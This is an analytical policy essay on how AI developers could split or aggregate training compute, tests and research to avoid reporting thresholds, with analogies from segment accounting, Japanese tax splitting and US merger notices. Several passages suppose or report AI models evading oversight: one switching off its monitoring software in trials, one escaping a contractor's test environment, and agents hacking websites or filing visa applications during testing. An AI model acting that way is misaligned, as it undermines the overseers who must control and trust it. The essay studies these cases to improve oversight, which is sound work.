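Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers as businesses, argued in a 2024 post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, that decentralised training could undermine compute thresholds altogether. He used the term for any training across several data centres, and pointed out that there are many ways to divide 10²⁶ operations. If a rule requires a data centre to check a customer's identity only above a certain amount of compute, a customer who knows that amount can stay below it at each data centre.

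Ball expected the methods to improve because almost everyone in AI research would benefit. Large companies want to combine their sites, while universities and start-ups want to pool the few chips they have. Chinese developers need to make the most of the chips they can get under American export controls. He did not expect OpenAI or another leading company to hide its training this way, and was more concerned about other actors.

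He also noted several open questions, including whether training could work across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have since shown that independent owners can train a model together, and the Pluralis contributors used a mixture of hardware. Both runs were tiny by frontier standards, so they don't show whether either approach works at larger scales.

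His argument is strongest against thresholds that apply to one facility or one customer account, because dividing the work reduces the total for each one. It is weaker against a threshold for the whole run, because a developer that performs 10²⁶ operations must file the same report whether it uses one place or 50. Dividing the run does, however, make it less likely that anyone will notice if the developer fails to file.

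The main counterargument is that frontier training still needs more hardware than anyone can easily conceal. Rahman considers it impossible to hide a frontier-scale data centre because it uses too much power and land. Epoch AI adds that governments can track a group of smaller sites if each is still large and dedicated fibre-optic cables connect them. It sees little reason for the leading companies to train over the ordinary internet when they can afford something more efficient. The newer methods reduce the communication that training needs, but not the number of chips.

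The hardware used by the companies that now train frontier models is hard to hide. Officials can find a large data centre from satellite images and electricity records, and a cloud provider knows how much capacity it has rented out. But this information does not show whether three sites spent the last quarter training one model, training three, or answering customers' questions. When a run is split across several providers, each sees only its own part. To calculate the compute used for one model, an official would still need the developer's records of which jobs contributed to it.

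## How much testing and experimental work do the reports leave out?

Those records would also list jobs that contributed to no particular model. Before a large training run, developers try out methods on smaller models and drop the methods that fail. After the run, they test the finished model. Little of this work belongs to any unit that a developer has to report, so it can be missing from a report even if nobody has reorganised a project or changed an entity definition.

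### What the EU leaves out of training compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Paragraph 122 gives examples of compute that a provider can ignore, such as the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. The table lists the other examples.

| Work left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | They diagnose the model without improving it |
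| Exploratory research | It improves the model only through what people learn from it |
| Failed experiments in generating training data | The developer discards the results, so the model never learns from them |
| Generating artificial training data that is publicly accessible | Nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | They guide the training but are not the finished product |
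| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | The chips repeat work they have already done |

The Commission does not explain the last two rows, so the reasons given there are inferences. The exclusion of auxiliary models is hard to reconcile with the broad rule, because compute used for a reward model improves the main model. The reward model scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the main model learns to give answers that score higher.

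Another good reason to leave out evaluations, which paragraph 122 does not mention, is that a rule meant to make AI safer would otherwise penalise safety testing. Suppose a model is at 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If testing counted, the provider could use only 2 × 10²³ FLOP for it before the model crossed the threshold.

The exclusion covers only "purely diagnostic" work, which can look the same on the chips as training. For example, a model may attempt 10,000 programming tasks while another program marks the answers. This is an evaluation if the developer only reads the marks, but reinforcement learning if the developer uses them to adjust the weights. A developer might also save the answers and train on the best of them six months later. The answers would then be private training data, and the developer should go back and count the compute that produced them.

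What counts as a failed experiment is similarly uncertain. In the Commission's own example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A provider might also try ten ways of generating data, use 2 × 10²³ operations on each and keep the output of only one. It would count 2 × 10²⁴ operations if this were one project with a selection at the end, but only 2 × 10²³ if it were ten experiments, nine of which failed. If the model had otherwise used 9 × 10²⁴, the first count would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, and the second would bring it to 9.2 × 10²⁴, below it.

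Reports can also leave out repeated calculations. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, including two for the forward pass. A developer short of memory may run that pass again, which raises the total to eight, a third more. The Commission lets providers estimate compute either from the model's design or from the chips' running time and speed. The design method gives six operations even if the pass is repeated, while the chip method may give eight unless the provider subtracts the repeated work.

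The EU AI Act also leaves out some models entirely, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A large experimental model may therefore need no notification, unless the company uses it internally in a way the Commission treats as placing it on the market.

American rules have no comparable list, but their thresholds have much the same effect. The BIS definition of training would have covered experimental runs, but almost all of them would have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The definition would not have covered evaluation.

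### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

The rules reasonably leave research out of the total for one model, but no other total includes it, and it may be most of what a developer does. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. About a tenth of that went on final training runs, which produced the versions OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating training data and other development work. The EU would count one part of this, the generation of private training data.

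The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was amortised, meaning OpenAI had spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Without that adjustment, the final runs' share would be about 12 per cent. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the share would be about 8 per cent.

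Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The lowest values give about $130 million and the highest about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI converted FLOP estimates into dollars. Its high estimate for GPT-4o was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the American threshold, so GPT-4.5 may have been the only one of these final runs large enough for a notice to BIS.

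The investor documents included projections for the last three months of 2024. It is also unclear how OpenAI distinguished training from research, but Epoch AI avoided that problem by adding the two together.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those figures with estimates for the models each company had released.

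| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40 per cent of the company's estimated spending on final runs went on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders. That would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's, and three companies are too few to show whether the suggestion is right.

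These are all shares of spending, whereas the reporting thresholds are set in operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's other work got half as many operations from each dollar as its final runs did, the final runs would still account for only about 18 per cent of the operations.

A report limited to final runs can therefore give the wrong impression of growth. GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This implies about $17 billion in 2025, up from nearly $7 billion in 2024. Both totals include serving customers, so not all the growth was in research, but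 an official who compared only the two models' training compute would have seen a decline.

### What counts as one assessment?

California's three-month summaries of internal-use risks cover testing directly, but developers can decide how to divide their testing into assessments because SB 53 does not define an assessment. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 refers to "a summary of any assessment", and the codified text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, refers to "summaries of any assessments".

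An assessment could be a single test, all the tests of one model, or a written judgement that draws on them. If it is a written judgement, a developer that had run 200 tests but not yet written its conclusions would have nothing to summarise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the developer also writes the framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk. So in practice the developer chooses the tests, decides which of them form an assessment and writes the summary.

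Combining assessments can make a serious result look minor. Suppose a developer tests whether a model tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The version its own engineers use has few safeguards and tries this in 8 of 200 trials, or 4 per cent. The version it sells has more safeguards and never tries in 1,800 trials. A summary of all 2,000 trials would give a rate of 0.4 per cent, but the duty concerns internal use, where the rate is ten times higher.

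A combined summary could also omit which version of a model the developer tested, what tools the model had and whether the developer later changed it. If engineers test a model in January and retrain it in February, a summary sent in April might describe a version that nobody uses any more.

SB 53 offers some protection against this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general could argue that 0.4 per cent was misleading, but would first have to find out about the 4 per cent. Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. A short summary gives those bodies little to check. California's Office of Emergency Services could ask for one entry per model version, with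 the number of trials and failures in each, but the statute does not expressly require developers to provide this.

### Who reports a contractor's tests?

Developers also pay other companies to test their models. In 2026, models from both Meta and Google were involved in incidents during tests with one such contractor, Irregular. If a similar test took place under SB 53, either the developer or the contractor might seem to be the one who should report it.

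The contractor would have no duty to send a summary, because that duty falls only on large frontier developers. The developer probably would have to send one, since "any assessment" is not limited to assessments it carried out itself. But the assessment must also concern internal use. A developer could argue that a contractor running the model on its own computers is an outside user, or that a test of what customers could do with the model does not measure risks inside the company. The results might then appear only in the transparency report the developer publishes on release, which must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

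An incident during the test might not be reportable either. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists four kinds of critical safety incident in the bill. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. If a model escaped from a contractor's test environment and entered another company's website without hurting anyone, the incident would probably fit none of these descriptions, because the model would have evaded the contractor's controls rather than the developer's. The contractor could still report the incident to the state, as members of the public can, but it would not have to.

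Federal officials seem inclined to hold the developer responsible. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the AI task force that President Trump set up in October 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes what he told developers about AI systems that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was considering mandatory reporting, and cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that one member of the task force is to develop ways for AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and other problems.

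Those plans concern failures, so they would not produce a count of tests. If a periodic rule required one, the developer and the contractor might both report the same test, or each might leave it to the other. A contractor that ran one set of tests on five companies' models could count it as one evaluation or five. The simplest fix would be to require each developer to report every test it commissions and name the contractor. Similarly, the Commission already attributes training done on a provider's behalf to the provider.

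### A proposal to report automated research

Some recent proposals would have developers report on their research as well. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that ARI wanted companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had called in August for quarterly reports to the federal government, and the October proposal may differ in detail from that scheme.

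ARI is concerned that AI systems could speed up AI research until models improve faster than regulators can update their standards, while people supervise less and less of the work. Its August scheme adapts the quarterly and event-based reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would report every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of its research is automated. The reports would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight.

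The scheme would apply to a company that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The blueprint does not specify whether experiments count as training for the spending test. A company with MiniMax's budget would have spent $141 million on training if experiments count, but about $32 million, below the threshold, if only final runs do.

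For each of four categories of research, the developer would report the share of compute used for work that AI systems did autonomously. This would cover many of the experiments and evaluations that the EU leaves out. It would also still work after some kinds of reorganisation, because splitting one autonomous job into ten doesn't change the total compute used.

A share does not measure the amount of work, however. If autonomous work doubled from 40 units of compute to 80, and all the work in the category doubled from 100 to 200, the developer would report 40 per cent both times. Moving work between categories can also change the share. If autonomous work stayed at 40 units but the developer moved 100 units of work directed by people into the category, the share would fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

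ARI would also require developers to report how much of the autonomous work people check, for example as the share of outputs that a person examined. This measure depends on what counts as an output. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes to a program and groups them into 20 batches, and a reviewer reads one change in each batch. The developer could report that a person examined either all 20 batches or 2 per cent of the changes. ARI leaves measurement rules to the regulator, which could specify what counts as an output.

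Good measures may take time to develop. In June, commenting on an earlier federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that metrics for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, did not yet exist. ARI's compute shares are a reasonable place to start because an auditor can check them against computer logs, but the auditor would still need a definition of autonomous work. For example, the blueprint does not specify whether a week of experiments run by an AI system would count as supervised if a researcher had approved the plan at the start.

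### Counting the research that Claude leads

People who study AI research disagree about how to interpret its automation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that some observers see the start of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary tools used in work that people direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

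The company's own figures vary with what they measure. News coverage of that paper gave two figures for the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, 80 per cent in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90 per cent in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of the share of research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude can write most of the code while leading only about a quarter of the research, because people may choose the questions and direct the projects.

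Any index of this kind depends on how the company divides its research into items. Suppose a developer has ten projects, three of them led by an AI model, and counts each project equally.

| How the developer records the work | Items the model leads | All items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten projects | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Four tasks for each project the model leads, one entry for each other project | 12 | 19 | 63% |
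| One entry for each project the model leads, four tasks for each other project | 3 | 31 | 10% |

Weighting each item by its compute or working hours would remove these differences. If the three projects used a fifth of the compute, the share would be 20 per cent in every row.

Weighting does not help if who leads an item depends on the item's size. For example, a researcher might choose the question for a project, and the model might then carry out seven tasks, from writing the code to analysing the results. It would be fair to record this either as one project led by the researcher, which makes the model's share zero, or as eight tasks of equal size, seven of them led by the model, which makes its share 88 per cent.

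The ratings also depend on the person or program that makes them. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models, and a different model might distinguish leading from assisting differently. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to come from record-keeping alone. Measuring how much of the rise came from record-keeping would require dividing February's work in the same way as August's and having the same model rate both.

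## What happened in other fields when reporting depended on how units were drawn?

In the late 1990s, a new accounting standard changed how American companies divided their business into segments. Companies had to divide earlier years in the same way, so researchers could compare the old and new reports on the same company for the same year. Economists have also studied how Japanese companies reacted to a tax advantage for small firms, and what happened when the United States stopped requiring notice of smaller mergers.

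### Segments in company accounts

A company with several lines of business publishes its total revenue and profit, then breaks them down by segment. Under the old standard, SFAS 14, American companies defined their segments by industry, but "industry" was so loosely defined that a diversified company could claim to be in a single, very broad one. In June 1997 the Financial Accounting Standards Board replaced it with SFAS 131, which required companies to report the segments their managers used to run the business, and IBM went from reporting one segment to reporting seven.

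Companies with several segments also had to restate at least two earlier years. Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, compared the restated figures for the last year of the old standard with those originally published. Mergers and closures could also have changed the figures, so Berger and Hann dropped any company whose two sets of segments differed in total by more than 1 per cent. They also combined segments that differed only in geography, such as Pepsi-Cola's North American and international businesses. This left 2,999 companies.

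| Segments reported for the same year | Companies under SFAS 14 | Companies under SFAS 131 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| Two | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| Three | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Four or more | 4.6% | 10.2% |

Of the 2,335 companies that had reported a single segment, 543, or 23 per cent, turned out to have more than one. Less than 2 per cent of the whole sample reported fewer segments than before. Growth explains little of the change, because only 37 of the 691 companies that reported more segments had a segment that might have just become large enough to report.

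The true effect may have been larger than 23 per cent. When companies with other changes are included, 36 per cent of the single-segment companies in Berger and Hann's sample became multi-segment ones. But some of the difference between the two figures comes from mergers and other real events, so the lower figure is safer.

The old reports had included all of a company's revenue but left out detail. The total was the same whether the company reported one segment or seven, just as a developer that merges twelve evaluations into one has still run all twelve tests.

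The missing detail mattered to investors. Berger and Hann forecast each company's earnings twice, once using its old segments and once using its new ones. Analysts already knew some of what the new segments revealed, but their forecasts became more accurate once companies published the new segments. Share prices had not fully reflected the information either, and some evidence suggested that investors had known less of the bad news than of the good.

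Investors often value a diversified company at less than its parts would be worth separately. This discount was small for the companies that had hidden their diversification, but after the new reports it grew to slightly more than the average for companies that had reported several segments all along. Companies also cut transfers of money between segments in the year leading up to the new report, and those whose reports showed larger transfers made larger cuts.

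Researchers disagree about why managers had hidden the segments. Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, studied companies that went from reporting one segment to reporting several under SFAS 131. They found that the hidden segments were in less competitive industries, according to *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting*, an Australian study, which suggests that managers wanted to keep rivals from seeing where the profits were. The Australian study contrasts this with Berger and Hann's finding that the hidden segments were performing badly, which suggests that managers wanted to hide weak businesses from shareholders.

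Both explanations could be right, for different companies. But they are inferred from the kind of segment a company hid, not from evidence of what its managers were thinking. Some managers may have reported one segment just because the standard allowed it and it was less work.

Because the three-month summaries are confidential, AI developers should be less concerned about revealing information to rivals, but they could be just as keen to hide poor results from whoever supervises the company. SB 53 does not define "assessment", which gives developers at least as much freedom as the word "industry" gave companies under SFAS 14.

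A regulator could copy SFAS 131 and ask a developer for test results in the form its own managers receive. Critics of the standard objected that companies organise themselves differently, so their segments are hard to compare, and that managers have reasons to manipulate internal figures. Both objections would apply to AI developers. Compliance may also be poor, since *Hidden Figures*, a working paper on SFAS 131, finds that about half the time, companies with several segments leave out key items the standard requires.

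Under the accounting standard SFAS 131, a company must explain any material difference between its segment figures and its overall results. California's AI summaries lack this protection. They do not have to include a total number of tests, so officials have nothing to compare the individual assessments with.

### Japanese companies below a tax threshold

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3 per cent in April 1989. A company normally paid the tax it had collected on its sales minus the tax it had paid on its purchases. To reduce paperwork, companies with yearly sales of up to 500 million yen, about $3.3 million, could assume their purchases equalled 80 per cent of their sales.

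This rule saved some companies money as well as time. Suppose a company had sales of 500 million yen and spent 65 per cent of that on taxable purchases. Under the normal rules it owed 3 per cent of the remaining 175 million yen, or 5.25 million. Under the simplified rules it owed 3 per cent of 100 million yen, or 3 million, saving 2.25 million yen (about $15,000). A similar company with sales of 1 billion yen saved nothing, but if it split into two equal companies, each could save 2.25 million yen.

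In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2006) looked for companies that had split for this reason. The data covered 13,760 companies in the 1988 financial year and 15,901 in 1990, all from groups with a parent listed on the stock market. After the tax began, companies with sales of around 475 million yen became 15.5 per cent more common, while those with sales between 570 million and 990 million became rarer. Splitting would produce this pattern, since a company with sales of up to 1 billion yen can divide into two that both qualify. The version published in 2009 also reports a cluster of companies just below the threshold.

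The pattern barely changed when Onji adjusted for differences in the companies' age, industry, workforce and other features. After this adjustment, the share of companies with sales between 400 million and 500 million yen rose from 3.5 to 3.8 per cent. The increase is small, and its statistical significance depends on how heavily the method smooths the data. When Onji repeated the test for 1998 and 2000, when there was no threshold at 500 million yen, the increase did not appear.

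A cluster of companies below a threshold does not prove that any of them split, because some might have turned away customers or recorded their sales under another company's name. Onji therefore also examined 7,619 subsidiaries that listed groups set up between 1985 and 1998, and checked how many had sales of 500 million yen or less a few years later.

| When the group set up the subsidiary | Threshold for the simplified rules | Share with sales of 500 million yen or less |
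|---|---|---|
| January 1985 to March 1989 | Tax not yet in force | 46.3% |
| April 1989 to September 1991 | 500 million yen | 53.1% |
| October 1991 to March 1997 | 400 million yen, with smaller savings | 48.8% |
| April 1997 to December 1998 | 200 million yen | 44.1% |

Onji estimates that the tax accounts for between 10.7 and 12.7 per cent of the new group companies from July 1988 to March 1991. The count starts before the tax took effect in April 1989 because the government's plans were already public by July 1988. Most of the response came within a year and a half of the tax taking effect.

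One trucking group set up a new company in November 1988 with the same representative, address and telephone number as an existing one. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, so a single company would have exceeded the 500 million yen threshold. The group added another company in 1990 and merged it into the existing one in 1994, after the government reduced the tax advantage.

This is stronger evidence of intent than the accounting studies offer, because the new companies appeared when splitting saved money and became less common when it saved less. It is still indirect, because Japan was in an economic boom that encouraged people to start companies of every size, and Onji had to separate that effect statistically. The increase in small subsidiaries also began to fade in late 1990, before the government cut the tax advantage. Onji attributes this to groups having already split off the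 parts that were easiest to separate.

The splitting cost the government little. Onji estimates the loss at 22 billion yen in 1990, about 0.5 per cent of the tax's revenue. That was 3.4 per cent of the total cost of favouring small companies, and nearly all the rest went to companies that had not split to qualify.

Far fewer splits could leave far more activity unreported in AI than in Japan. The companies that qualified for Japan's simplified rules made up 96.7 per cent of businesses but only 19 per cent of turnover, so most turnover came from companies well above the threshold. A few developers do nearly all frontier training. If one of them divided a run of 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations into four, a large share of the country's reportable training could go unreported under a rule like the one BIS proposed.

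The reward for splitting is also different. Some Japanese groups split to save $10,000 to $25,000 a year, though Onji found a clear response only among those with smaller parents. If 15 developers had shared the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected reporting to take, each would have spent about 330 hours, or $33,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A company with $500 million in revenue would not reorganise to save that. It might reorganise to keep a model secret or to avoid questions about its safety, but the Japanese study cannot show how strong those motives would be.

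How easily a unit can be separated also matters. Japanese groups often split off their transport divisions, which could run fairly independently. An AI developer would probably find it easier to move testing or the generation of training data to another company than to give up its main training runs. Japan also had rules against splitting, but Onji considers them easy to avoid, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave under a stricter law.

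### American mergers after the threshold rose

In the Japanese case, companies changed their units to fit below a threshold. In 2001, the United States changed the threshold instead. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the competition authorities before a large merger and wait before completing it. Congress raised the threshold from between $10 million and $15 million, depending on the details of the deal, to $50 million, but did not change which mergers were legal.

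In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared mergers that a new threshold had exempted from notification with larger ones that still required it. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. A boom or recession should affect all of these, so a rise only in newly exempt mergers between competitors would probably be a response to the threshold.

Notifications fell by 70 per cent, and investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors became more common among the exempt deals. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the increase at about 324 a year, roughly a tenth of the sample's yearly average of 3,180 mergers between 1994 and 2011. The estimate hardly changed when he left out mergers worth more than $150 million, or those in the software industry.

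The fall in notifications and the rise in mergers are separate effects. Officials stopped being notified of many mergers as soon as the threshold moved, even if the companies behaved as before. The extra 324 mergers a year came later, as companies responded to the lack of scrutiny. An official who had only the notifications would have seen an apparent collapse in mergers while competitors were buying each other more often. Wollmann could see both effects because a commercial database recorded mergers whether or not anyone had notified the government.

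Wollmann's study does not measure splitting. The Act forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid a notification, and violations would be hard to detect in the data. Buyers and sellers like round numbers, so 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, compared with only 31 in the nearby ranges he lists, which run from $49.75 million to $50.25 million. That spike would hide any smaller cluster just below the threshold.

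There is better evidence that companies kept quiet about exempt deals. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* covers more than 123,000 mergers, almost 60 per cent of which had no published price. After 2001, mergers without a published price became nearly 50 per cent more common relative to those with one. Many law firms had warned clients that announcing an exempt deal could alert the authorities to it.

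Wollmann also worked out some of the missing prices from company accounts. Listed companies must report the total cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and published a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between about $10 million and $100 million, large enough to matter. The original study had left out all deals without a published price, so it missed many of the mergers that followed the change.

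Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the new threshold led to more mergers but objects that Wollmann's study cannot show they did any harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, but these codes are often far broader than a real market. Companies might also have merged more because merging had become cheaper, or because they no longer feared that officials would mistakenly block a harmless deal. The authorities had blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after, which is too few to show an effect on enforcement.

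Lower costs alone do not explain the result well, because they should have encouraged mergers between companies in different industries too. The fear of a mistaken decision is harder to rule out. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, Congress also removed a rule at the same time that had required notice of some deals because of the percentage of shares involved, so the higher threshold may not account for the whole effect.

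Later research on kidney dialysis provides some of the evidence of harm that Stapp found missing. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers between dialysis providers almost completely escaped enforcement, reduced local competition and made care worse. It estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought about $2 billion in benefits. The result may not hold in other industries, because dialysis patients need a clinic nearby and even a small merger can remove their only alternative.

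AI rules can likewise stop covering companies that have not changed. When New York replaced its spending test with a revenue test, a start-up with no sales no longer counted as a large developer. The merger evidence suggests that such a company might then also behave differently, for example by testing less or publishing less about its models. That evidence is only suggestive, because officials who are notified of a merger can block it, whereas a developer filing a quarterly summary is not seeking approval.

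The merger threshold now rises with the size of the economy, and the latest figure is $133.9 million (WilmerHale, *2026 HSR Threshold*, 2026). The AI compute thresholds are fixed, so more training runs will cross them as developers use more compute. If California followed the merger rules and raised its threshold, officials would need to recalculate earlier years under the new figure to tell whether the number of frontier developers had really changed.

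### Measuring the effect for AI developers

No comparable measurement appears to exist for AI reporting. California's summaries, the only periodic reports in force, began less than a year ago, and their required contents include too little detail for anyone to repeat Berger and Hann's comparison.

Onji's method would not work either, because there are too few developers. In the Japanese data, 3.5 per cent of companies were in the band just below the threshold before the tax. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, and 3.5 per cent of 15 is about half a company. A researcher could instead look for a cluster of training runs just below 10²⁶ operations, but would need records of runs that developers do not have to report.

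AI also has no good equivalent of Wollmann's database. Outsiders estimate the compute used for many released models, but only roughly. Epoch AI's highest figure for the cost of training GPT-4.5 was about nine times its lowest. An error that large could easily hide the difference between one reportable run and several smaller ones. Unreleased models may have no outside estimate.

Some reorganisations should be rarer in AI development than they were in Japan, for two other reasons. A leading developer could not move its main research to another company as quietly as a trucking group can register a subsidiary, and the new company would need chips, which are expensive and hard to get. Neither obstacle applies to changes inside the company, where engineers can record one training job as four without moving any chips.

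There are so few developers that a direct test is also practical. SFAS 131 led almost 3,000 companies to describe the same year in two ways, and an authority with the power to ask could have 15 developers do the same for a single quarter.

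## Which aggregation rules hold up when units are redrawn?

If 15 developers each described the same quarter in two ways, an authority would learn how much the choice of units matters, but it would still have to decide which description to require. That decision depends mainly on the aggregation rule, which determines the units a developer must add together before it applies a threshold or reports a total. A rule can require developers to add up compute across a corporate group, over a rolling period or along a model's lineage (the record of the earlier models, weights and training runs behind it). It can also remove the threshold for any developer already covered, or include a general ban on fragmentation.

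### Everything under common control

Suppose a law required all companies under common control to add up their training compute before comparing it with the threshold. The two subsidiaries that each used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on one model would then have a combined total of 1.6 × 10²⁶, no matter how their parent divided the work.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a rule of this kind to collect greenhouse gas reports from oil and gas producers. A producer may run hundreds of wells that each emit less than the reporting threshold of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The federal regulation *§ 98.238 Definitions* (eCFR) therefore defines a production facility as all the well equipment under common ownership or control in a single geological basin, "including leased, rented, or contracted activities". A company with 100 wells in one basin that each emit 600 tonnes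 a year has a single facility that emits 60,000 tonnes, so it must report.

Petroleum geologists mapped the basins, so a producer cannot move their boundaries. It also cannot shrink its facility by renting equipment or hiring another firm to do some of the work. The definition combines all of a company's pipelines that gather oil and gas from wells in a basin, even if they do not connect. Under BIS's definition of a cluster, by contrast, a company could keep its sites separate by linking them with slower cables. A hardware rule modelled on EPA's would add up all the chips a company controls, whatever the network between them.

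EPA's air permits use a narrower test. *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (Federal Register, 2016) treats equipment as one source only if it belongs to the same industry, has the same controller and stands on "contiguous or adjacent properties". Two wells 30 kilometres apart would normally be separate sources for a permit, but they can belong to the same facility in a greenhouse gas report. A company can therefore change which equipment counts as one source by spacing it out, much as an AI company could have changed what counted as one cluster under the 2023 executive order by using three data centres instead of one.

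AI training has no equivalent of a basin. The nearest thing is a worldwide total for the group, but work can still drop out of that total if it moves to a company the group does not control. Including contracted work would restore any model that an outside company trained on the developer's behalf. It would still omit a model that the start-up, 30 per cent owned by the parent, trained for itself.

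The EPA scheme excludes research and development from every category of emissions (eCFR), which would be a poor model for AI. A similar exclusion could leave most of a leading developer's compute unreported, since only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs.

The scheme may not last, because EPA proposed in September 2025 to end most of it and suspend oil and gas reporting until 2034. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* reports that EPA had not finalised the proposal when it extended the deadline for 2025 reports to 10 March 2027. The definition therefore remains in force for now.

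### A model's whole lineage

A group-wide total does not show how much compute went into any one model. A lineage rule does, by calculating:

lineage compute = the sum of the compute of every training run in the model's history, with each run counted once

Stopping a run and restarting it under a new name does not change the compute total, because both parts belong to the same history. Nor does passing the model to another company, provided that the rule counts all training of the weights, whoever did it. In the earlier chain of four unrelated companies, each could add up to a third of the original compute without becoming a provider under the EU guidelines. Under a full lineage rule, the company whose training took the total past the threshold would have to report.

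The hardest decision is whether to count a teacher model's training as part of its student's history. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU AI Act was drafted. Distillation, artificial training data, reward models and training for reasoning can now use a lot of compute too, and regulatory frameworks often leave that compute out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run.

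Counting the teacher's compute in each student's total would close the distillation gap, but these lineage totals can't be added up to measure a company's scale. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations and then four students with 0.1 × 10²⁶ each. Every student has a lineage total of 5.1 × 10²⁶. Adding the five models' totals gives 25.4 × 10²⁶, although the chips performed only 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations, because the teacher's training is counted five times. An official can still compare each lineage total with a model threshold.

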